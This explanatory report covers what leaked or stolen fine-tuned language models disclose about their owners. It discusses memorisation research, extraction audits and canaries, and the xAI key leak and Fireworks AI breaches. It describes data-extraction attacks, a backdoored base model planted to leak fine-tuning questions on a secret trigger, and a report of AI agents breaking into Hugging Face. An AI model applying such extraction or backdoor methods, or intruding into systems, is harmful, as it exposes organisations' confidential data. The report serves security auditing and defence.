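# What a stolen or leaked AI model can reveal about an organisation's weaknesses, and how to limit it

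## What a model can reveal about the organisation that runs it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model by running it over a large amount of text and, at each token, slightly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, inspect and retrain the model without involving its owner.

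Many organisations train a general model further on their own records, or connect it to their internal files, so that it can answer questions about their business. The model then contains some of that information or can retrieve it. Someone who steals the model, finds a leaked copy or chats with it may learn things the organisation never meant to publish, including its own weaknesses.

### A support assistant as an example

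A company with a few thousand employees might have an IT support desk that has collected 40,000 incident tickets, each with an employee's description of a problem and a technician's reply. The company downloads a base model, a general model that others can build on, and fine-tunes it by continuing its training on the tickets, so that it learns the desk's vocabulary, products and usual remedies. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives two reasons why companies fine-tune models: it embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than supplying documents with each question, and it shortens the input, which makes each answer cheaper.

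The company then builds an assistant around the model. Before each conversation, the software inserts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about which systems the desk supports and when to call a human. The software also searches the company's manuals, network diagrams and recovery plans for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, a process called retrieval. According to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), a model cannot inherently tell a user's instructions from retrieved text unless the software marks the boundary.

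A company might train a model on its tickets and have it retrieve the recovery plan. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so a thief who copies only the weights gets traces of the tickets but not the plan, unless the company also trained the model on the plan.

The security team has its own detection model, trained on past attacks, which marks incoming emails as suspicious or harmless. This model can reveal the company's weaknesses in a different way from the assistant.

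### Five things the models can disclose

Most obviously, a model can reproduce an exact record. Suppose a technician once pasted a shared administrator password into a reply, and another ticket lists the firewall's software version. If the assistant reproduces either, an outsider has a working password or knows which published flaw to try. Researchers call this data extraction.

The model can also reveal facts about its training data as a whole, such as the share of tickets about laptops that fail to install updates, or a rise in complaints about overtime. Researchers call extracting such facts property inference. An attacker could use the update failures to judge how much of the company is still vulnerable to old flaws, and the complaints to decide where to look for an employee willing to take a bribe.

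The subject of the fine-tuning data may also help an attacker. If the tickets used for fine-tuning mostly concern one supplier's remote-access product, an attacker who learns only that would know whose software to study.

The assistant can also disclose documents it is connected to. In the example, a recovery plan might show that the backups are on the same network as the servers they protect, so one attack could destroy both.

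Finally, a detection model can reveal which cases it misses. An attacker who finds that the email model passes fake invoices with a certain layout can use that layout to get them into every inbox the model filters.

### Four kinds of access

What an attacker can learn depends on their level of access. Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree on what grey-box means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access to the probabilities a model assigns and some of its internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, system prompts, document stores and tool records around a model, but not to its weights. These are very different things to lose, so plainer names help.

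With text-only access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. Every employee who uses the assistant has at least this much access. With probability access, the attacker also sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which some providers return with the answer. With weight access, the attacker has a copy of the weights. With system access, the attacker reaches the software around the model: its instructions, connected documents, logs and tools. One break-in can give an attacker several of these kinds of access, but the table lists them separately.

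| Disclosure | Text-only access | Probability access | Weight access | System access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record | Possible | Possible; the attacker can also rank guesses | Possible, with unlimited private attempts | Only if logs or documents contain it |
| Fact about the data as a whole | Possible, from many answers | Possible | Possible, with unlimited answers | Only if logs or documents reflect it |
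| Subject of the fine-tuning | Partly, by questioning | Partly | Yes, by comparison with the base model | Often, from the instructions |
| Connected document | Only what retrieval puts into the input | Same as text-only | No, unless the owner trained on it | Yes, directly |
| Cases a detection model misses | By trial and error, in the owner's sight | Faster, since scores show near misses | Yes, in private | Partly, from logs of past verdicts |

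Even someone who can only see a model's text output can estimate some properties of its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, had them generate thousands of new ones, and measured what share involved a woman. When the models had been trained on whole conversations, that share was usually within a few percentage points of the true share in the training data.

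Having the weights helps an attacker most in working out what a model was fine-tuned on, because the attacker can compare the stolen model with its public base. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent given the results of such a comparison was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad topic of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details, as agents that could only chat with the models. However, those models had very narrow training, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces of the fine-tuning.

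There is least evidence for detection models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks, cites work from 2017 that used a copied model to craft inputs that fool a classifier. An attacker could plausibly do the same to an email filter, but this work does not show how often that would succeed.

### Why a model stores some records and not others

Memorisation, in which the weights hold particular training text that the model can reproduce, results from how training penalises poor predictions. For each token, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. In the support tickets, thousands of examples help to predict the word after "please restart the", but nothing helps to predict the digits of a password. Training can therefore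 lower the penalty on those digits only by memorisation, which ties them to the words around them.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this account with made-up files on job applicants. The model had to produce each applicant's "portal number", which the researchers had calculated from details in the file using a hidden rule. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost no numbers, but when the rule was too hard to learn, it linked each number to the applicant's name instead. The researchers conclude that a model first learns what records share and then, if training continues, what is specific to each.

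Repetition is the best-established cause. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 unique, made-up email addresses and phone numbers (known as canaries) in fine-tuning data, some of them once and others up to 50 times. They then gave the model the words that came before each value and checked whether it supplied the rest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, reproduced 16% of the values that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Google's Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the values that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared fifty times. A number of repetitions that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. The set-up favoured the attacker somewhat, because the fine-tuning included the task of writing out personal details.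 Still, a shared password that technicians have pasted into twenty tickets is clearly more likely to leak than one that appears once.

Whether a model memorises a secret also depends on whether it could copy the secret from the question during training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on customers' questions to a bank, with a four-digit code in each planted reply. When the question also contained the code, the model could copy it perfectly after 64 appearances, but once the researchers removed it from the question, the model typically ranked the true code little better than chance among the 10,000 possibilities. When the researchers blanked out the code in the training question, so that the model had to supply it, 16 appearances were enough for the true code typically to rank first.

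For the support desk, this separates two kinds of ticket that look alike. When a technician repeats a serial number from the employee's message, the model mostly learns to copy, but when the technician adds a password that the employee did not have, the model learns to recall it. This distinction holds when the company trains only on the replies, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did. If it trains on whole tickets, the model must also predict the employees' messages.

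A model can also memorise rare secrets more strongly when they are mixed with ordinary data. Developers usually hold back some data and stop training when the model no longer improves on it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues put 20 examples, each containing an unguessable number, into a training set of 2,000 otherwise ordinary ones. When they trained on the 20 alone, this rule meant stopping after a single pass. With the larger set, the model kept improving on the ordinary examples for several more passes, so it saw the 20 secrets more often and memorised them far more strongly. Twenty tickets about an old payroll server, among thousands about printers, would be at the same risk, and the usual measure of training progress would show no problem.

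More passes over the training data generally mean more memorisation. In the same experiments, memorisation kept rising until roughly ten times the best stopping point, then levelled off. Smaller training sets also increased it, because each record had a larger share in the adjustments to the model.

A company that moves to a larger model without changing its training settings should expect a leak to expose more of its training data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same data and measured the share of passages that each could continue word for word. A tenfold increase in size multiplied that share by about 2.5 for chatbot conversations, 2.7 for computer code and 6.8 for web text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, working with smaller models, found no consistent effect of size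 when they stopped training each model at its own best point. In one of their data sets, the largest model memorised most when all sizes used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and least when they lowered its rate. Both results can be right, since Borkar and colleagues kept their training settings fixed.

The kind of text matters at least as much. For one model, Borkar and colleagues measured rates from 0.015% of passages for web text to 4.6% for emails from Enron, the failed energy company. Emails and support tickets are full of repeated headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages. Much of what a model trained on tickets can recite would therefore be boilerplate, but this can include server names and internal addresses.

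*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes from research on large models that most training text seems to leave no detectable trace. The records most at risk are those that the model is trained on many times and that nothing else in the data helps to predict.

### Patterns that no single record contains

The company can stop the model memorising passwords by finding and deleting them from its tickets, but training also captures facts that no ticket states. Suppose 30% of tickets open with a failed update. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives such openings a probability of about 30%, so training pushes it towards the true share. Removing any one ticket would hardly change that figure.

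Models can sometimes state a fact that their training data only implies. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed place, "City 50337". Each training example gave one distance, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and say which country it was in and what people ate there. In another test, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

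The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so results from 2024 probably understate what current models can do. The company's risk is that a model could combine scattered remarks about slow log-ins, expired licences and postponed upgrades to describe a neglected system, even if no employee had ever written such a description.

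### Personal privacy and an organisation's confidentiality

The experiments with planted email addresses and phone numbers, and with files on job applicants, measured what a model reveals about individuals. Huang and colleagues observe that most work on privacy in machine learning likewise focuses on protecting individuals, whereas an organisation may need to keep facts about a whole data set confidential. Their examples are that a business's customers mostly have low incomes and that a hospital has many HIV patients. Neither fact identifies anyone, and some facts about an organisation, such as the version number of its firewall, do not concern people.

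Some of the research on personal data should also apply to secrets such as passwords, because a password, much like a phone number, is a string that can't be predicted from the surrounding words. Noor and colleagues caution that their recovery rates may not hold for other kinds of secret, so their figures are best used to identify what makes leakage worse, not to predict how often passwords could be recovered.

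Protections designed for personal data work less well for facts about an organisation. Removing names from the tickets would help protect employees, but it would not change the share of failed updates. Even differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can change the trained model, does not hide a fact that thousands of tickets support together. Bhatt and colleagues make this point about business secrets spread over many related records. They argue that extending the guarantee to whole groups of records reduces accuracy too much to be practical. They favour giving a fine-tuned model only to people who are already allowed to read all of its training data, an approach that Microsoft sells in its Copilot Tuning product. That would keep pay policies from unauthorised colleagues, but it offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

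*CI-Work* (2026) uses a set of office scenarios to test whether AI assistants pass on material that the recipient should not see. The models were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, but they still tended to disclose internal drafts to external recipients. Those drafts were in the assistant's input, not in its weights. There is much less evidence about what fine-tuning itself reveals of a company's affairs.

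## How models leak, and what each kind of leak hands over

A "leaked model" can mean anything from a password for chatting with the model to a complete copy of its weights, so an organisation that learns of a leak first needs to establish what the outsider obtained. The 2025 leak at xAI exposed a password of this kind. The 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI were closer to a leak of the full weights, and Fireworks took more than a month to discover how much the intruders had reached.

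### The xAI key leak

Software usually connects to a company's model through an application programming interface (API) and identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. In early 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left such a key in code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models as well as xAI's public ones.

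That count came from GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys. Its system had alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's reward programme for security flaws, and a few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. Deleting the code stopped new people from finding the key there, but anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it until xAI switched it off. KrebsOnSecurity gives no date for that, so the key worked for at least the 59 days between the two warnings.

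Whoever held the key could use the API as if they were the employee. This gave them text-only access to each of the models, or probability access if the API also returned token probabilities. It did not give them a copy of the weights or the training data. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicised the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to users' data. A GitGuardian executive suggested that an attacker might alter the models or plant code in xAI's software, but the reporting does not show that the key allowed either.

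The evidence about what xAI trained the models on is also indirect. One model was named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", and GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said it "looks like" xAI had fine-tuned some models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. Caturegli thought the private models were probably trained on proprietary data. Neither described a model reproducing a SpaceX or Tesla record, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. xAI could also have given the model that name because it was built for SpaceX's staff.

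Even so, the list of models alone showed which of Musk's companies probably had their own models, and roughly when xAI had made one of them. Another entry, "tweet-rejector", sounds like a filter for posts on Twitter. If it was, someone with the key could have submitted posts to see which ones it let through, as an attacker might do with the support-desk company's email filter.

Nobody has publicly reported extracting a secret from these models, and access alone is not evidence that anyone did. An outsider would have had to find the key, ask a question that produced a memorised answer, and recognise that answer as true. But 59 days is long enough to send many prompts, and because the key also opened xAI's public models, an outsider could have put the same questions to both sets of models and looked for differences. xAI could have known more than anyone outside, because an API's operator can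 record which key queried which model and when.

### What the intruders took from Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and offers tools for training them. Most of the models are open, meaning anyone can download the original weights, but customers can add their own data. A break-in at such a supplier can therefore expose many organisations that have done nothing wrong.

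*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes two bulletins from Fireworks AI. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, which included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, or to the prompts and answers passing through its service.

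On 24 October an intruder got in by another route, through a breach the day before at a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The intruder ran an unauthorised program on those machines. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said this second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

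The second bulletin, of 9 November, listed many more losses. Fireworks had hired investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks, who found that the October intruders had reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruders had also reached what Fireworks called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal ties those three items to the early-October breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the second break-in. A customer would need Fireworks to confirm which breach caused its own loss.

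Some headlines claimed more than the bulletin did. The headline of *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the leak affected model weights and training data, but the article describes the weights as incomplete and belonging to some customers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report from mainland China, describes "unfinished" weights and fragments of datasets.

"Incomplete" and "unfinished" could describe different losses. If the intruders copied only some of a model's files, they may be unable to run it, although they could still examine the parts they have. But much fine-tuning produces only a small add-on to the base model, and a thief who has the whole add-on and can download the public base has the whole fine-tuned model. If Fireworks meant instead that training was still under way, the files could be a working model that had made fewer passes over its data and had probably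 memorised less than the finished one would.

Customers had probably trained some of these weights privately, since they use Fireworks to train models and, according to reports on the bulletin, the weights were in customers' accounts. But Fireworks has not publicly said whose weights they were, which base models they came from or whether customers had trained them on confidential records. Some could have come from experiments on public data. There is good evidence that intruders reached some customers' weights, but none yet that anyone took a complete model trained on a company's private records.

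The thieves may have wanted access to models they could resell, rather than the information in the weights. Fireworks links the attack to a criminal group that practises "LLMjacking", the theft of access to language models for resale. Greig reports that Google's investigators had seen such theft run up more than $100,000 in charges for one victim in a day. The same investigators found that some of these groups specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others. This motive is only slightly reassuring to a customer whose files were also stolen, because people who sell stolen access could also sell stolen files.

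### What Fireworks' customers reported losing

Notices from individual customers are more specific than the bulletins, and they describe losses of data, not weights. Notion, which makes workplace software, explained in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that it had used Fireworks to run open models and to classify conversations between its users and its AI assistant. The intruders obtained transcripts of some of those conversations from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, only the text of a chat could link it to a person or company. Notion still advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

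A supplier's assurance can be true and still mislead. 杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence of prompts or outputs leaking from its live service, which by default keeps no record of them. Notion's transcripts leaked because they were in a dataset for a separate feature. A company given a similar assurance should ask where else the supplier holds copies of its conversations.

Notion's understanding of its loss changed within a week. On 2 November Fireworks told it about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to contain made-up test conversations and no customer data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed which dataset the intruders had reached. Early in an investigation, "no evidence of access" mostly reflects how much the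 investigators have checked so far. A company that had closed its inquiry on 2 November would have told its customers that they were safe.

In *An update on our recent security incident*, the coding company Cursor described a more damaging chain of events. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of its coding assistant at work, which it was permitted to use for training models. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records. A small number contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into some of the online tools Cursor uses. They then reached archived source code, customer-support emails and more credentials. On 29 October they used one stolen credential to put a malicious program in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons, where up to 5,000 users may have downloaded it in about 11 hours.

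Cursor's case is a useful comparison for an owner worried about secrets inside a model. Someone who steals training records can search them for every credential the company forgot to remove. If they steal only a model trained on those records, they have to extract the credentials from it and will get only those it memorised. For exact records, losing the training files is therefore usually worse than losing the model, and a company that learns its model has leaked should check whether the files were stored with it.

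Uber lost data by a third route. David says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October to read drivers' licence details in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts never went off. David also notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at all three companies.

### Access an owner can revoke and copies an owner cannot recall

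The xAI key and a full copy of a model's weights put an owner in very different positions.

| | Leaked key | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider can do | Question the model through the owner's service | Run, inspect and retrain the model anywhere |
| Whether the owner can end it | Yes, by switching off the key | No |
| What the owner can observe | Each query, if the service keeps logs | Nothing after the copying |
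| Limits on the number of attempts | Any that the owner's service imposes | Only the thief's time and computing power |
| Effect of better attack methods next year | None, once the key is off | The thief can try them on the same copy |

The last row matters because AI systems and attack methods are improving quickly. A test that recovers nothing from a model today is weak evidence that someone with a copy will recover nothing in two years. After switching off a leaked key, the owner needs to worry only about the answers outsiders collected while it worked.

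Those answers can't be recalled either, and neither can any files obtained with a key. When Cursor deactivated the key it had given to Fireworks, the attacker could no longer use it to copy records, but the credentials in the records already copied remained useful until Cursor and its customers replaced them. Cursor replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen.

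Some of the contents of stolen weights can lose their value in the same way. If the support desk changes the administrator password that its model memorised, a thief who later extracts the old one gets only a hint about how the company chooses passwords. Updating the firewall makes a memorised version number harmless. The company cannot so easily change the layout of its network, its dependence on one supplier or the mood of its staff. These facts go out of date slowly, and a thief can keep looking for them as long as they remain true.

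Logs are less dependable than the table suggests. Scott Piper of the security company Wiz examined the file storage offered by six smaller cloud companies and found that only two offered logs of access to the stored data, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. A company that keeps its weights with one of the other four may learn that an intruder had a valid credential but never find out which files they copied. Even good logs do not raise an alarm by themselves when an intruder uses genuine credentials, as happened at Uber.

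Privacy settings can also hinder an investigation. A service that keeps no prompts or answers gives an intruder less to steal, but if someone misuses a key, the owner may be able to count the queries but not read them. The owner then cannot tell idle curiosity from a systematic search for passwords.

### Few confirmed thefts of private weights

Very few thefts or leaks of privately trained weights from 2025 and 2026 have been publicly confirmed. The Fireworks breach appears to be the only one in which a company has acknowledged that intruders reached customers' weights, and those weights were probably privately trained, though this has not been established.

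Other incidents that sound similar exposed something other than a model's weights. In September 2025 a fault in Google's Vertex AI service sent some answers from other companies' models to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025). That November an attacker stole details of some OpenAI users from Mixpanel, a web analytics supplier, but OpenAI said the theft included no chats, API requests or keys. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that unreleased OpenAI models later appeared briefly in a product menu, where some customers could try them. Those customers had text-only access, and no weights were lost. The intrusion into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, involved the material around a model.

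In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, and moved through its internal systems (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Intruders at such a company may be able to copy private weights, but a break-in doesn't prove that they did.

Such thefts may be more common than this short list suggests, because an owner without access logs may never notice one. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches also mostly concern personal data. Uber notified state attorneys general about driving licences, but a company that lost only a model trained on network diagrams might have no similar duty. For now, the public record is too incomplete to estimate how often private weights are leaked or stolen, or how often anyone uses them to study their owner.

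### What the owner must establish

The owner needs answers to the same five questions however the model leaked. They should treat each answer as provisional while the investigation continues, given how much the accounts from Fireworks and Notion changed.

- Which version of the model did the outsider reach? The support desk may have one version from before it removed passwords from its tickets and another from after. If the outsider has only some of the files, or a version from partway through training, the owner should record exactly which.
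- What had the company trained that version on? An owner who kept the exact training data can search it directly for credentials, which is quicker and surer than trying to get them out of the model. The search has to include earlier rounds of training. If the support desk built on a model that the personnel department had already fine-tuned on staff surveys, the weights may carry traces of both.
- Which base model did the company start from? If it is public, a thief can compare the two and look for what the company added. If the leaked files turn out to be the public model unchanged, they disclose only that the company uses it.
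- Which connected systems could the outsider reach? The answer should cover document stores, logs, tools and any keys in the model's settings, as well as whatever those keys open in turn. Cursor's attacker started with training records and ended up in its customer-support emails.
- For how long did the outsider have access? The period starts when the exposure began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. For a key, it ends when the owner switches the key off. For copied weights it has no end, but the date of the copy still matters, because nothing the company added to its training data afterwards can be in the thief's version.

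## Testing whether exact records can be recovered

An owner that knows which version of its model leaked, and what data it trained that version on, can use data extraction as an audit to test how much of that data the model reproduces. The owner has an advantage over a thief because it holds the original records and can check every answer against them.

### The basic test

The auditor takes a record from the training data and splits it in two. For the support desk, the first part might be a technician's reply up to the password, and the second part the password. The auditor gives the model the first part and checks whether the model's continuation matches the second part exactly. Repeating this for many records gives a recovery rate, the share of records the model completed correctly. Researchers call text that passes this test "discoverably" memorised, because someone who already has the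 training data can discover it.

The recovery rate depends partly on the length of the openings and on what counts as a match. Longer openings generally give higher rates because they point more clearly to one record. For passwords, only an exact match should count, because a password with one wrong character is useless. An inexact description of the company's backups, however, could still give an attacker most of what they need, so an auditor should count passwords, addresses, version numbers and longer passages separately. The auditor should also give the same openings to the base model, which wasn't trained on the tickets, to find out how many of the values it produces anyway.

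### Why the number of tries matters

Most assistants pick each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same opening can lead to a different continuation each time. Suppose one try produces the secret with probability *q*. If the tries are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the model produces a password once in a thousand tries on average (*q* = 0.001), an auditor who tries once will almost certainly miss it and may report that the password is safe. With 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 3,000 tries it is about 95%.

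An owner with the weights can calculate *q* without making any of these tries. The model assigns a probability to each token of the true password, given the tokens before it, and *q* is the product of those probabilities. If the password is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.5, *q* is 0.5^10, which is also about 0.001.

This calculation detects secrets that a simpler test can miss. Some auditors make the model always output its most likely token, so it gives the same answer on every run. If a wrong token is slightly more likely than the right one at even one position in the password, that test will never produce the password, but an attacker who samples at random eventually will.

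Even an attacker who can make unlimited tries gets mostly wrong answers. With *q* = 0.001, a thousand tries produce one true password on average, and the attacker still has to work out which answer it is.

### Canaries and the exposure score

The tickets may contain too few real passwords to measure reliably how often the model reveals them. A company can get a better measurement by planting made-up records, called canaries, in the training data before it trains the model. A canary might be a reply in which a technician gives a random nine-digit code. Nobody is harmed if the code leaks, because the company invented it. The code is also random, so the model is very unlikely to assign it a much higher probability than other codes unless it has memorised it.

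To score a canary, the auditor ranks every possible code by how likely the model finds it, with the likeliest first, and notes where the true one comes. The exposure score, measured in bits, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

There are a billion possible nine-digit codes, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the true code first, log₂ of the rank is zero and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the highest possible score. If the true code comes thousandth, log₂ of the rank is about 10 and the exposure is about 19.9 bits. That is still a serious leak, because an attacker who tried codes in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses, while blind guessing would take about 500 million on average. If the model had learned nothing about the code, the code's rank would be random, and the exposure would be below 1 bit half the time.

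Ranking a billion codes takes a lot of computing, so an auditor may instead compare the true code with a random sample. If the true code ranks above all 1,000 codes in a sample, its exposure is very likely above 8 bits, but the auditor cannot tell from the sample whether it is 10 bits or 29.9.

A code can have high exposure but a low *q*, because it can rank first out of a billion and still have a probability of only one in 10,000. Someone with text-only access would need thousands of tries to see it once, but someone with the weights could search directly for the most likely codes and would find it much sooner. An owner whose weights have leaked should therefore worry about a canary with high exposure even if it never appears in ordinary answers.

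Canaries show what happens to real secrets only if the two are similar. The support desk should plant several canaries in the technicians' replies, where real passwords occur, and repeat each a different number of times. The codes must be random, because a made-up password that follows a common pattern could rank high even if the model hasn't memorised it. The company also has to plant them before training, so they can't help an owner whose model has already leaked without them.

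### Security details from threat reports

The published experiment closest to the support desk's problem is in *CTIGuardian*, where Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. This information often includes software versions, email addresses, internet domains, computers' numerical (IP) addresses, and the port numbers through which their programs accept connections.

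The researchers started with Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and trained it on a public database of software flaws. They then made two models from it by training each for 14 passes over a different dataset. One dataset, APTQA, had 5,093 records that they built with GPT-4 from public notes on hacking campaigns. The other, CTI-MITRE, was a public collection of 12,945 sentences about attacks, each labelled with a code for the technique involved.

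The researchers removed the sensitive values from the training text and prompted the models with what was left. They then counted how many of the removed values appeared in the models' continuations.

| Type of value | Recovered from the APTQA model | Recovered from the CTI-MITRE model |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 18.5% |
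| Domains | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 20.4% |

The model produced some of these values without being asked for them. An ordinary opening sentence about an attack could lead it to add an IP address, so an employee with no bad intentions might also receive one.

The percentages probably overstate what the models memorised. A value counted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even if the opening came from a different record. Port 80 is the standard port for unencrypted web traffic, so a model might well mention it without having seen these reports. Batan Arachchige and colleagues suggest that ports and software versions leaked more because common values occur in many records, which also makes removing the duplicates impractical.

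The researchers did not report the same test on a model without the fine-tuning, which would have shown how many matches came from general knowledge or luck. That comparison is especially important here because the reports were public, so Llama 2's original training may have included some of them. During fine-tuning, the researchers penalised errors only in the model's responses, and in CTI-MITRE the response was the code for the technique. If the IP addresses were in the descriptions, the fine-tuning did not directly train the model to predict them, and it is unclear why the model produced 12% of them.

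The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on security reports can output real technical details from them, but much weaker evidence of how often a company's own details would leak. The addresses in these reports often belong to attackers, while the support desk would worry about the addresses and software versions on its own network.

### Answers to known questions

An attacker may know or guess the questions in the training data and want the answers. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) first tried asking the model directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a public set of questions and answers, asked it 10,000 questions and found no exact matches between its answers and those in the training data.

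The failures mostly began with one early difference. If the training answer opens with a line of code and the model opens with a friendly phrase, the rest of the model's answer differs too. Li and Wang checked this on 100 of the questions by giving the model the correct answer so far at every step, and it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy is ordinary skill with language, since many tokens in any answer are easy to predict, but it suggests that the model had retained more of the training answers than it reproduced on its own.

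A rough calculation shows why length matters. If each token had an independent 83% chance of being right, a run of ten would be entirely correct about 15% of the time, and a run of 100 less than once in 100 million. Short secrets such as passwords may therefore be easier to recover whole than long documents, provided the model learned their tokens as well as ordinary ones.

Li and Wang's own method, Differentiated Data Extraction, uses token probabilities to find the places where the model might have produced different text. It explores those alternatives and compares them with a base model's output. They tested it on two models with 7 billion weights each, one trained on 3,000 programming problems and the other on 3,000 mathematics problems.

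The improvement was modest, averaging about 10% in relative terms across all the tests. Each extracted answer was scored by how many short runs of words it shared with the original, where 1 means identical. When the attacker knew the whole question, the average score for programming rose from 0.65 with simple questioning to 0.68, and for mathematics from 0.39 to 0.45. When the attacker had only a quarter of each mathematics question's sentences, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.26. In a separate test on 100 mathematics questions, the share of outputs containing at least 25 tokens in a row from the original rose from 14% to 21%.

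Whether an inexact copy matters depends on the secret. An answer that resembles the original but has the wrong password is useless to a thief, while an explanation of how the company restores its backups could be useful even if half the wording has changed. The experiments covered programming and mathematics, where questions have a limited number of good answers, so some of the similarity would have occurred without memorisation.

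Li and Wang also tried two older attacks that need no knowledge of the training data, making 10,000 attempts with each. Automatic checks found some matches, but these were mostly strings such as numbered multiple-choice options, and the researchers found no real recovery of a training record when they read them. An attacker who knows nothing about the data can therefore do very badly, at least with these methods.

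### A base model designed to leak

Most companies do not make their own base model, and its supplier can prepare it to leak. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious supplier. They trained public models from the Qwen and Llama families to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until someone supplies the right trigger. After a second developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the secret instruction makes it repeat questions from that data.

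Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the prepared models for five passes on 5,000 questions and answers, then attacked them with text-only access. In their realistic setting, the attacker did not know how the private questions began, so used common opening words from public datasets. The best attack recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly. In an ideal setting, where the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, it recovered 94.9%.

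The attack used a very large number of tries. In the realistic setting, Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 answers for each opening word that seemed to work, from a list of 50 to 300. The ideal figure took 200 answers for every question in the training data, or about a million in all. A company monitoring its service would have a good chance of noticing so many requests.

With 15,000 answers, one backdoored model revealed about 40% of the questions, compared with less than 10% for the same model without the backdoor. The backdoored models did as well as the originals on general ability tests, so a company would not notice anything wrong from their performance. If the trigger was a meaningless string, asking for training data in plain language did not expose the backdoor either.

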